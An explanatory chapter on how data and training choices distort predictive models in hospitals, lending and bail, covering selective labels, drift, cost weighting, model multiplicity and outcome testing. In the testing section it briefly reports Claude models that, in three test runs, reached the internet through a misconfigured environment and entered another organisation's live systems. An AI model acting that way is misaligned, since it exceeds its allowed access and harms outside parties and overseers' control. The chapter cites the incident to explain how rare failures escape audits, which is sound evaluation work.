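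Some labels record what somebody decided rather than what was true. *Bias in medical AI* points out that a diagnosis often reflects one clinician's subjective decision. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes a similar fault in arrest records. Labels can have this fault even when the developers have chosen the right target. A hospital may want to predict infections, for example, but its records contain only the infections that a doctor thought to look for.

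Developers often label untested patients as negative. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared testing rates for Black and White emergency patients at two American teaching hospitals, matching them on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the Boston hospital, White patients had a blood culture, which detects serious infections, in 10.3 per cent of visits, and Black patients in 9.5 per cent. If infections were equally common in both groups and the same share of cultures came back positive, the labelled infection rate would be about 8 per cent lower for Black patients.

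For troponin, a blood test for heart damage, the difference was reversed, with rates of 19.3 per cent for Black patients and 17.2 per cent for White patients. The hospital therefore can't assume that label errors always disadvantage the same group. Chang and colleagues could not measure the effect on a model, because nobody knows the true diagnoses of the untested patients.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recommends asking how each label came about, including who was tested, who was referred and which groups were more likely to be missing or miscoded. A check of the label's overall accuracy can easily overlook these patterns. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a language model labelled LinkedIn data for a study of pay. The cases it missed tended to be better paid, and these misses accounted for all of the bias in the result.

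### Whether the relevant cases are present

A table can have perfect labels and still leave out cases that matter. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600, of whom 60 (10 per cent) default, and rejects 400, of whom 120 (30 per cent) would have defaulted. If the lender had approved everyone, 18 per cent would have defaulted, but its records cover only the 600 borrowers, whose default rate is 10 per cent.

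These are selective labels, because an outcome exists only where an earlier decision allowed one. The 10 per cent figure is correct for the approved borrowers, but it becomes a source of loss when the lender trains a new model on their outcomes and uses it to judge all applicants, including the kinds of people the lender used to reject.

Few lenders know how large this gap is, but Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, measured it by approving 1,967 applications at random. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, report that 66 per cent of these borrowers fell at least three consecutive months behind on their payments, compared with 39 per cent of the 39,579 applicants whom Monedo had accepted in the normal way.

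Without such an experiment, a lender has to infer whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two assumptions to make this inference. The first is that, among people with the same recorded features, approval was unrelated to whether they would repay. The second, called overlap, is that people with every combination of those features had some chance of approval, so that there are outcomes to learn from.

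Staff who override a model can break the first assumption. In an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, staff may reject applicants who have a court judgment against them, even though the model approved them. If the data doesn't record the judgment, these applicants will look like safer people who got loans. A fully automated lender avoids this problem but tends to violate overlap, because no one who fails a strict cut-off gets a loan.

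The same problem arises in medicine, where it is called verification bias. Doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites evidence that judging a model on those patients alone can substantially misstate its performance. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites similar findings for lending, where results from approved applicants misrepresent both a model's accuracy and its fairness.

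Some groups appear in the training data but have too few records to learn from. Suppose a table contains 9,900 urban patients and 100 rural ones, and the true admission rate is 20 per cent in both groups. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance, is 0.4 percentage points for the urban rate and 4 points for the rural one. Another 10,000 urban records wouldn't improve the rural estimate, but another 300 rural records would halve its standard error, provided they come from typical rural patients and not only those who can reach the clinic.

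### Missing outcomes in the bail study

American judges decide whether defendants await trial in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied whether a model's predictions could improve these decisions. The researchers could observe crimes only by defendants whom judges had released. If the model recommended releasing someone whom a judge had jailed, no record could show what that person would have done if released.

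To deal with this, they used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges are stricter than others, but strict and lenient judges get similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 135 commit a crime. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 84 do.

From the 900 defendants the lenient judge released, the model selects the 200 with the highest predicted risk. If 70 of these committed crimes, jailing all 200 would leave 700 people free, including 65 offenders. The model would then have jailed as many people as the strict judge and prevented 19 more crimes. We don't have to guess how the people the model leaves free would have behaved, because the lenient judge released all of them.

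However, it can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. The study's best-known results come from a simulated policy that reduced crime by up to 24.7 per cent at the judges' jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9 per cent at the same crime rate. Either change would mean releasing some people whom judges had jailed, so these figures depend partly on estimates of what those people would have done. A man jailed because he made threats in the courtroom may be more dangerous than a released man with an identical file. An estimate based on the file would then understate his risk and make the model look too good.

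Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the potential gains are large even after allowing for such concerns. They also checked whether the model reduced overall crime at the expense of other goals judges care about. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could achieve the same gains while reducing racial disparities.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, use differences between judges to correct the model itself. The same method works for the lender if it assigns applicants to loan officers at random. Suppose officers who approve 60 per cent of applicants see a default rate of 10 per cent, and those who approve 80 per cent see 14 per cent. A straight line through these two points reaches 18 per cent at 100 per cent approval, which is the true default rate among all applicants.

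On data from New York City, the corrected model's mean squared error was 12.1 per cent lower than that of a model trained in the ordinary way. The ordinary model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 percentage points higher than it gave White defendants who were equally likely to reoffend or miss court, and the corrected model removed this disparity. The method needs enough variation between judges, and its results are least certain when even the most lenient judge jails many people, because the line must then extend far beyond the data.

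### Whether the data still describe the cases

Distribution shift can make even complete and correct records misleading. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that forecast which callers will hang up before anyone answers. After the centre reorganised its staff, fewer callers hung up. Models trained on basic features from before the change had an AUC of 0.32 to 0.38 in the final period. Guessing would score 0.5, so these models usually ranked a caller who hung up below one who stayed. Models trained on data from after the change scored 0.72 to 0.77.

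Adding measures of the centre's operations to the old data raised the AUC to 0.715 with one learning algorithm and 0.549 with another. This suggests that a model predicts better after a change if its features describe what has changed, though newer data still worked best.

*Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of intensive-care patients in the Polish region of Silesia, distinguishes level drift from structural drift. In level drift, the overall risk rises or falls but each feature keeps its relative importance, so developers only need to re-estimate the baseline. In structural drift, the relative importance of the features changes, so developers have to refit the model.

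Between 2010 and 2020, 15 of the 37 adjusted associations between patients' features and death changed significantly. Many of these changes offset each other, so the old model still ranked later patients well and only its baseline needed correcting. A hospital that refitted its model every time one association changed would do a lot of unnecessary work.

The drop was much larger in *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, where a model's AUC fell from 0.924 on data from 2020 to 2023 to 0.586 on cases from 2024. The share of infections resistant to every drug had halved, from 75.7 to 37.6 per cent. That change alone would not lower the AUC, which doesn't depend on how common resistant cases are. Either the relation between the features and resistance had changed too, or the earlier figure had overstated the model's performance. With only 60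 cases from 2024, it is hard to tell which.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. In all four, the predicted probabilities drifted away from the observed frequencies, often before the ranking became detectably worse. This drift was more closely associated with the availability and timing of the input data than with the mix of patients. Missing or late inputs gave an early warning, whereas outcomes often arrived too late to do so. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that late inputs caused the drift, but counting missing values every week takes little effort.

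### When decisions change the data

The hospital's own model can also make its training data misleading. Suppose 100 patients each have a 50 per cent chance of admission without the care programme and a 20 per cent chance with it, and the hospital enrols everyone whose predicted risk is above 30 per cent. In the first year the model predicts 50 per cent, so the hospital enrols all 100, and about 20 are admitted. After the developers retrain it on that year's records, the model predicts 20 per cent, so the hospital drops these patients, and about 50 are admitted. The next model predicts 50 per cent again. If the hospital retrains every year, there will be about 30 avoidable admissions every second year, even though each model describes the previous year accurately.

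Researchers call it performativity when deploying a model changes the data it was meant to predict. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) notes that shift caused by the model and shift from outside usually occur together, and studies when repeated retraining can keep up with both. The hospital needs to distinguish the two. Retraining on recent data helps if admissions fell because of a mild winter, but if they fell because the programme worked, the hospital should record who was enrolled and predict what their risk would be without the programme.

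Rejections produce a different kind of feedback. If a lender approves few self-employed applicants one year, the next model will have few of them in its training data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that a group can eventually vanish from the data altogether. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a minimal example in which a model accepts only one type of applicant and all of them turn out well. Training then pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed, because the data contain no bad outcomes. Language models can face similar feedback. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes systems whose updates change the data later used to train them.

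The difference between Monedo's 39 and 66 per cent is a measured effect of a lender's decisions on its data. This effect is easier to follow through many rounds of retraining in a simulation, where researchers know whether each rejected applicant would have repaid. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that receives 500 batches of applications and retrains its model after each one, using data only from the applicants it approved. Evaluating the model on past borrowers suggested that about 1.4 per cent of the loans it approved would go bad, but the figure was about 21 per cent on a representative sample of applicants.

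### Whether more data solves the problem

Developers often respond to poor results by collecting more data. This works when the problem is sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the population. Quadrupling the number of records halves the standard error, which helps with random label errors, and with small groups if the new records include them.

It doesn't help with systematic errors. Suppose the lender estimates the default rate for all applicants from its 600 approved borrowers. The estimate is 10 per cent with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, while the true rate is 18. The expected squared error is

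systematic error² + standard error² = 8² + 1.2² ≈ 65.5

With 60,000 approved borrowers, a hundred times as many, the standard error falls to about 0.12 points, but the expected squared error falls by only about 2 per cent, to about 64.0. The lender may well be worse off, because the usual 95 per cent confidence interval has shrunk from roughly 7.6–12.4 to 9.8–10.2, which makes the wrong answer look almost certain. *Who Is the Regression About?* makes the same point about labels from language models, citing a proof that their bias does not shrink as the sample grows, though the standard error does.

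In Kozodoi and colleagues' simulation, the lender's model improved as records accumulated, but it never performed as well as a model that also learned from the rejected applicants' outcomes. On average, the share of bad loans among those the lender's model approved was about 6 percentage points higher.

Which records the lender collects matters more than how many. Using Monedo's 1,967 random approvals, the rate of bad loans among all applicants can be estimated with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. An estimate based on the 39,579 ordinary approvals is off by 27 percentage points.

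### Remedies and their costs

A hospital can correct wrong labels by rechecking them, but the work needed per correction depends on which labels it rechecks. In the disease example, rechecking all 9,250 positive labels with a perfect test would correct 4,750 of them, or about one in two. Rechecking the negative labels would correct only about one in 180.

Software can suggest which files to read. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) adapts confident learning, which finds cases where a model predicts something other than the recorded label with high confidence. It then compares how often this happens in each group and in which direction. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) estimate how strongly each training case affects a model's predictions. When they flipped 20 per cent of the labels in one class of chest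 X-rays, the mislabelled images consistently had higher influence scores.

Flipped labels are probably easier to find than many real errors. If a hospital has always undertested one group, a model trained on its records will learn the same error, so its predictions will match the incorrect labels. Software also can't supply results for tests that were never done.

Experts can sometimes estimate the missing outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses their judgements for patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes. This is sensible because the experts may share the beliefs that led to the treatment decisions.

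Reweighting is cheaper, since it uses only existing records. The lender gives more weight to borrowers who resemble the applicants it usually rejects. Suppose 500 of its 600 borrowers are salaried, with a default rate of 8 per cent, and 100 are self-employed, with a rate of 20. Among all 1,000 applicants, 600 are salaried and 400 self-employed. Weighting the two groups by their shares of all applicants gives

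0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.8%

The reweighted estimate is above 10 per cent but still well below the true 18 per cent, because the lender rejected the riskier people within each group. Reweighting would be enough only if rejected applicants defaulted as often as approved ones with the same features. It also makes the estimate noisier, because each self-employed borrower counts 2.4 times and each salaried one 0.72 times.

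Kozodoi and colleagues used the random approvals to compare reweighting with reject inference, which means guessing the labels of rejected applicants. Their own method first discards the rejected applicants who are most or least like the accepted ones. A simple model then labels the remaining applicants it is most confident about, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged training set. The results below are for approving the safest 20 to 40 per cent of applicants.

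| Treatment of rejected applicants | Bad loans among those approved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 23.9 |
| Label all of them as bad | 31.4 |
| Reweight the accepted applicants | 23.5 |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' method | 22.1 |

In the simulation, the proposed method recovered only about a quarter of the loss from selective labels. A crude correction gave worse results than no correction. When staff overrode the model in more than 20 per cent of cases, an older method, designed for when the reasons for rejection are hidden, did better. A lender rarely knows which method suits its data unless it has some random approvals to test the methods on.

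Random approval requires the fewest assumptions, but the lender loses money on the bad loans, and borrowers who can't repay may be worse off too. Suppose the lender approves 40 of its 400 rejected applicants at random. About 12 will default. If each default costs $1,000 and each repaid loan earns $150, the experiment costs 12 × $1,000 − 28 × $150 = $7,800. Combining these 40 loans with the 600 ordinary ones gives an estimate for all applicants that is centred on the true 18 per cent, with a standard error of about 3 points, which is a large improvement on an error of 8 points.

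A hospital could similarly leave some eligible patients out of its programme at random to learn what happens without it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory and clinical considerations can restrict such untreated groups. These concerns are weaker when there are too few places for all eligible patients, because a lottery among those with similar scores does little harm. In either case, the experiment needs repeating from time to time because random samples go out of date like any other data.

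## Choosing the training settings

The care programme lost 15 admissions a year in training. Its developers could have avoided some of that loss without changing the label or the table of past patients, by choosing a different model size, penalty, stopping time or weighting of errors. Some of these choices affect the test score, but others change which patients get a place without changing the score.

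### Three parts of a model's error

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007), compare a trained model with the best possible predictor, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss on new cases. The trained model's expected loss is higher, and they split the difference into three parts:

excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error comes from the family of models the developers chose. If the family contains only straight-line relations, but risk rises steeply after age 80, even the best model in it will be wrong about some patients. Estimation error arises because training searches for the model that fits the table best, which is rarely the one that would predict new patients best. Optimisation error arises when training stops before it finds the best fit.

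Suppose the best possible predictor has an expected loss of 0.30. The best model in the chosen family has a loss of 0.34, the model in that family that fits the table best has 0.37, and the model the developers deliver has 0.38. The approximation error is then 0.04, the estimation error 0.03 and the optimisation error 0.01, so running the same training for longer would help the hospital very little.

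The hospital can't convert these figures directly into admissions, because a wrong probability matters only if it changes a decision. Estimation error comes partly from the data, since a larger table would reduce it, and partly from training, since a smaller family of models would also reduce it. The 15 admissions are what better settings could have recovered from the same table.

### Model size, penalties and stopping time

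A larger model family usually reduces approximation error and increases estimation error. For a model that adds up weighted features, Bottou and Bousquet give an upper limit on estimation error proportional to √(features / records). They note that this limit is often pessimistic, but it shows how the best family size depends on the amount of data. In the invented example below, estimation error equals √(features / records).

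| Features | Approximation error | Total error with 10,000 records | Total error with 160,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

With 10,000 records, 100 features work best, and with 160,000 records, the best number rises to 400. A hospital that collected the extra records but kept using 100 features would miss part of the improvement.

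The penalty λ also limits complexity, so developers can choose a large family and control estimation error by raising λ instead.

The right stopping time depends on whether data or computing time is scarcer. If data is scarce, developers can let training run until the optimisation error is negligible. If time is scarce, Bottou and Bousquet recommend stopping earlier and using the time saved to process more records. The training loss is only an estimate of the loss on new cases, so there is little point in minimising it precisely. They favour stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each randomly chosen record instead of after a pass through the whole table. It is slow to find the exact minimum, but for large tables it gives the best predictions in a limited time.

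Stopping training early can make the optimisation error negative. This happens when further training would mainly fit chance patterns in the table, so the unfinished model predicts new patients better than the model that fits the table best.

The trade-off between approximation error and estimation error doesn't always hold. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) points out that it doesn't follow from splitting the loss into these two errors. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), very large neural networks don't necessarily predict badly, even though the trade-off suggests that some are too large to learn at all.

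Developers therefore have to try different settings and compare the results on patients kept out of training. If longer training improves the predictions, optimisation error was part of the problem. If a larger model improves them, approximation error was part of the problem. If training on half of the records makes them much worse, estimation error is probably still large, and more records would help.

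### Two ways to allow for unequal costs

A false alarm for pneumonia inconveniences a patient, while a missed case can be fatal. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) consider a miss that is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Developers can train the model normally and then lower the decision threshold. The care programme's threshold was 0.1 because a miss was 9 times as bad as a false alarm. The same calculation for pneumonia gives a threshold of 0.01, which means treating every patient whose probability of pneumonia is above that.

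They can also put the costs into training, by multiplying the loss on every true case of pneumonia by 99. For patients whose true probability is p, a prediction of r then has an expected loss of

−99p × log r − (1 − p) × log(1 − r)

This is lowest where its slope is zero, which requires 99p / r = (1 − p) / (1 − r). Solving for r gives

r = 99p / (99p + 1 − p)

Weighting turns a true probability of 0.01 into a prediction of 0.5, 0.05 into 0.84, and 0.5 into 0.99. If both models learned every patient's true probability, treating patients with weighted predictions above 0.5 would therefore select the same people as treating those with ordinary predictions above 0.01.

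The threshold is easier to change. If the hospital decides that a miss is only 49 times as bad as a false alarm, it can move the threshold to 0.02 without retraining the model. *Predict-then-optimize or predict-and-optimize?* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that sets a separate threshold for each case. Suppose a bank can check a payment for $10 and recover the full amount if it is fraudulent. It should check a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud is above 1 per cent, but a $40 payment only when the chance is above 25 per cent.

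A threshold works only if the predicted probabilities are accurate, especially those close to it. If the model predicts 0.5 per cent for patients whose true risk is 2 per cent, the hospital will leave them untreated. Developers can compare the predictions with observed frequencies and correct the predictions, or search for the threshold with the lowest total loss on data from patients not used in training.

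### Why the results differ when learning is imperfect

Real models don't learn every patient's true probability. Autor and colleagues divide a classifier's work into learning to tell cases apart and choosing what to predict given what it has learned. Weighting handles the choice correctly, as the formula shows, but it can weaken the incentive to learn. Training adjusts the model in whatever direction reduces the loss, so the incentive is the amount by which better predictions would reduce it.

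Suppose a model gives the same prediction to two equally large groups of patients, one with a 20 per cent risk and the other with a 60 per cent risk. If positive cases are weighted 99 to 1 over negative ones, the best predictions are 0.96 for the first group and 0.99 for the second. Because these are so close, separating the groups reduces the weighted loss by only 7 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the ordinary loss. At very low risks, separating the groups reduces the weighted loss by a larger percentage than the ordinary loss.

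| Risks in the two groups | Fall in ordinary loss | Fall in weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 13% | 7% |
| 0.2% and 1.8% | 7% | 15% |

With a threshold of 1 per cent, the hospital would treat everyone in the first row, so it needs only the distinction in the second. Weighting can therefore direct learning towards cases where what the model learns changes a decision. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, and that it might work best where early learning is very easy. Otherwise, a model may need to learn the obvious differences first, because the same signs can help with the doubtful cases.

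### Experiments with X-rays and photographs

Autor and colleagues compared the two methods on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none, and on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs in 10 or 100 categories. They used a 121-layer neural network for the X-rays and a model with 86 million parameters for the photographs. In each test they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other. They either trained with these weights, or trained normally and then applied the formula to the predictions.

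The table shows averages over five runs. A lower weighted loss is better. The decision score adds up the weights of the correctly classified images, so a higher score is better.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, adjusted afterwards | Decision score, weights in training | Decision score, adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
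| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ordinary training followed by the adjustment had a lower weighted loss than weighted training in every test, although weighted training optimises that loss directly. For every class except infiltration, the worst run with the adjustment beat the best run of weighted training. Developers also give rare classes more weight just because they are rare. When Autor and colleagues did this with the X-rays, adjusting afterwards was again better, by about 4 per cent on both measures.

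The effect on decisions was much smaller. The score rose by about 6 per cent for pneumonia but didn't change for an enlarged heart or infiltration. The hospital might gain little, because the care programme has only two possible decisions for each patient, and an earlier study that only classified X-rays as showing pneumonia or not found an economically small effect.

*Misaligned by Design* is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. Its table reports each run at the point in training where it did best on the test images, which overstates the performance of both methods. This choice doesn't explain the pneumonia result, because adjusting afterwards gave a lower weighted loss at every stage of every run.

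The experiments show which method did better but don't establish why. Estimation error might explain the results just as well as weak incentives do. Only about 190 of the training X-rays, or 0.3 per cent, showed pneumonia, but after reweighting they made up nearly a quarter of the total weight. Chance features of those few images could therefore have had a large influence. In the ten-category photographs, the cats made up 92 per cent of the weight, so the other nine categories had little influence.

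Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that ordinary training should then have done better than weighted training even without adjustment, but it did worse. This objection is weak, because unadjusted predictions don't reflect the 99-to-1 costs, so their weighted loss would be poor even if the model had learned very well. If estimation error is the cause, the disadvantage of weighting should shrink as the number of images grows, and this would be easy to test.

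### When weighted training does better

*Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2025) gives an example in which no threshold can correct the result of ordinary training. Each patient has two measurements, x₁ and x₂, and the true risk depends on their ratio. The model can only use a weighted sum of the measurements, so it can't represent the risks correctly. Ordinary training produces a model that ranks patients by x₁ alone.

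Consider two such patients:

| Patient | x₁ | x₂ | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | −1.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| K | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7% |

With a threshold of 1 per cent, the hospital should treat J and not K. But the model ranks K above J, so any threshold that includes J also includes K. The correct rule is to treat a patient when x₁ is above −2.3 × x₂. This rule uses a weighted sum of x₁ and x₂, so the simple model can represent it even though it can't represent the risks. Training with a suitable loss function that includes the costs will find this rule.

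The conflict with the X-ray results is smaller than it seems. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove their result for small models, whereas Autor and colleagues used large ones. The proof covers losses built directly from the costs of each decision, but it requires stronger assumptions for the weighted loss that Autor and colleagues tested. On real datasets, Finocchiaro and colleagues found the advantage mainly with very simple models.

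Theoretical work on a wider range of decisions supports this division. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) shows that training on decision loss helps when the model family is wrong, while ordinary training can be better when the family is nearly right. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that ordinary training does better if the family contains the true model and there is enough data.

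Separate predictions can also fail when a decision depends on several of them together. Suppose half of the patients would accept a place, and the average gain from a place is 10 units of health. Multiplying the two gives a predicted gain of 5 units per offer. But if the patients who would accept would gain nothing, the true gain is zero. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* presents cases in which predicting first is worse by an unlimited amount, and others in which it is the best method.

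Experimental results are less clear-cut than the theory. On nine real datasets, Vanderschueren and colleagues found that including costs in the decision generally worked better than including them in training or in both. Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty*, trained deep neural networks with losses derived from uncertain error costs, and these beat the usual loss even on plain accuracy. So using a large model doesn't guarantee that ordinary training is best. *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part II* (2015) tested AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers, and found that adjusting the threshold did worse than two ways of weighting the training and better than another.

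Developers can also use smaller weights in training and make up the difference by adjusting the threshold. In *Cost-Sensitive Classification*, a 1995 study of decision trees, a program that faced a penalty of $1,000 per error did best after training with a penalty of $500. For pneumonia, developers could train with weights of 10 to 1. A true probability of 0.01 would then become a prediction of about 0.09, so they would set the threshold there.

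For the care programme, ordinary training with a threshold is the sensible starting point because it is simple and the hospital can later revise the costs it assigns to errors. If the model is small, its developers should also train a weighted version and compare the total cost of each version's errors on patients not used in training.

### Equal scores, different decisions

Suppose two models each make the right yes-or-no decision for 900 of 1,000 patients. If both are wrong on the same 100, they agree on every patient. If their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 200. If their errors are independent, they would disagree on about 180.

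Models with equal accuracy can also have very different costs. With the 99-to-1 costs, a model whose 100 errors include 20 misses has a total cost of 20 × 99 + 80 = 2,060, while one whose 100 errors include 80 misses has a cost of 7,940. Scoring the models by cost would separate these two, but many models would still tie.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the test score don't determine which of many models training will produce. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) uses the term Rashomon set for all models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Developers may get one of these models rather than another because of the random seed, which determines such things as the model's starting values.

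Other settings have a similar effect. *The Role of Hyperparameters in Predictive Multiplicity* (2025) examines how tuning these settings changes individual predictions, and cites evidence that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) and the penalty can change them greatly. It also warns that a model can treat groups fairly on average and still make arbitrary decisions about individuals. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) adds that the sample matters too, since a hospital that happened to record different patients would have trained a different model by the same procedure.

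Chance differences between training runs can be as large as the effects developers are trying to measure. In the pneumonia tests by Autor and colleagues, the decision score for ordinary training with the adjustment ranged from 0.296 to 0.318 over five runs. That range is wider than the 0.017 average difference between this method and weighted training. Someone who trained each model only once could have concluded that they were equally good, because the best run of weighted training also scored 0.296. Decisions about individual patients may vary more than these totals, because opposite changes cancel out in a total.

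Disagreement between models doesn't always mean a loss for the hospital. If two patients would benefit equally and one place is left, the programme prevents the same number of admissions whichever of them gets it. The patient who misses out may still object that the random seed decided her case. The hospital does lose when the models predict the label equally well but select patients whose health differs. It can then benefit by choosing the model whose patients have the worst blood pressure or blood sugar readings. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, cites work that used such ties to select fairer or more robust models without losing accuracy.

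### Finding the unstable decisions

The hospital can find out which decisions depend on arbitrary choices by repeating the training:

1. Decide in advance how far below the best score a model may fall and still count as equally good. With 1,000 test patients and an accuracy of 90 per cent, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so smaller differences mean little.
2. Train the model 20 times with different seeds. Then vary the penalty, the size and the sample of records, and keep every model that scores well enough.
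3. For each patient, count how many of these models would give her a place.
4. Decide the cases on which the models disagree in some other way.

The models should all come from procedures the hospital might really have used. *Observational Multiplicity* points out that it is often trivial to construct a model that matches another on nearly everyone but differs on one chosen person. Counting such models would make every decision look unstable.

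Suppose the hospital keeps 20 models, each of which selects 1,000 of the 10,000 patients. All of them select the same 850, and 300 other patients are each selected by half of the models. No model selects the remaining 8,850. The hospital can enrol the 850 with some confidence that their selection didn't depend on the seed. It then has 150 places for the 300 patients, and could have nurses read their files, or hold a lottery if the files don't help.

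Averaging several models makes decisions more stable, but it doesn't settle the closest cases. If 90 per cent of possible models would select a patient, a majority vote of five models selects her about 99 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent would, the vote selects her only 68 per cent of the time, so a vote of five other models could easily reject her. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* lets its ensembles abstain on some cases. In its experiments, ensembles of only five models substantially reduced disagreement and improved accuracy. A hospital still needs someone to decide the cases on which the ensemble abstains, and should count that work as part of the cost.

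Agreement between the models is not evidence that they are right, because all 20 learned from the same label and the same table.

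## Testing a system against its outcomes

Twenty models that agree can all be wrong about the same patients, so the hospital also has to compare their decisions with what happens to the patients. It can do this before launch with records kept out of training, and after launch by monitoring the system in use. Both kinds of test depend on how many cases the hospital checks and whether anyone records the outcomes that matter.

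### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of its decisions. The chance that n independent checks find no failure is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 0.3 per cent and 1,000 checks, this chance is about 5 per cent. A hospital that finds no failures in 1,000 checks can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. In general,

95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / n

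If the hospital checks 1,000 decisions and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the system fails in fewer than about 3,000 of every million decisions. To show with the same confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 checks with no failures. If it finds one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of checks, so it needs about 47,000 checks.

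Some serious failures are rarer than that. Krentsel and colleagues cite a review of 141,006 test runs of Anthropic's Claude models. In three of them, a model reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and entered another organisation's live systems. A random check of 1,000 runs would have had a 98 per cent chance of missing all three, and a check of 30,000 would have had about a 50 per cent chance.

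The formula assumes that the checks are a random sample of the decisions the system will make. Ten checks on each of 100 patients provide little more evidence than one check on each if the system tends to fail the same patients every time. A bound for all patients doesn't hold for every group. If only 20 of 1,000 clean checks concerned rural patients, their failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. If checkers notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

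Reusing a test weakens it too. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a model, each of which fails in 2 per cent of cases. Each version has a 13 per cent chance of passing all 100 checks in a test. If the versions' failures are unrelated, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will pass them all, and the developers will want to release that version. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a final evaluation on cases that nobody used during development.

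### Outcomes that nobody observes

Hospitals often follow up only the patients whom a model flags. Suppose a model flags 500 of 10,000 patients for a disease, and doctors confirm it in 200. The hospital knows that 40 per cent of the flags were right, but it doesn't know how many cases the model missed.

The hospital can fill this gap with a random audit, testing 300 of the 9,500 patients the model did not flag. If all 300 are healthy, up to 1 per cent of the 9,500, or 95 people, could still have the disease, so the model found at least 68 per cent of all cases. If 6 of the 300 have the disease, the best estimate is 190 missed cases, and the model found only about half. At $100 per test, the audit costs $30,000 either way, and nearly all of that is spent on testing healthy people.

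An audit can't show what would have happened under a different decision. A patient in the care programme who stays out of hospital might have stayed out without it. Random assignment can't show whether she would have either, but it does show the average difference the system makes.

MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, ran such a trial in 2019 for an alert about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs. The trial covered 598 emergency patients with sepsis, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. Doctors and pharmacists saw the alerts for 285 of them. For the other 313, the system recorded the time of each alert but did not show it to anyone, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with visible alerts and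 3.0 hours without. Over four weeks, the median patient spent 24.1 days alive and out of hospital with visible alerts, and 22.5 without.

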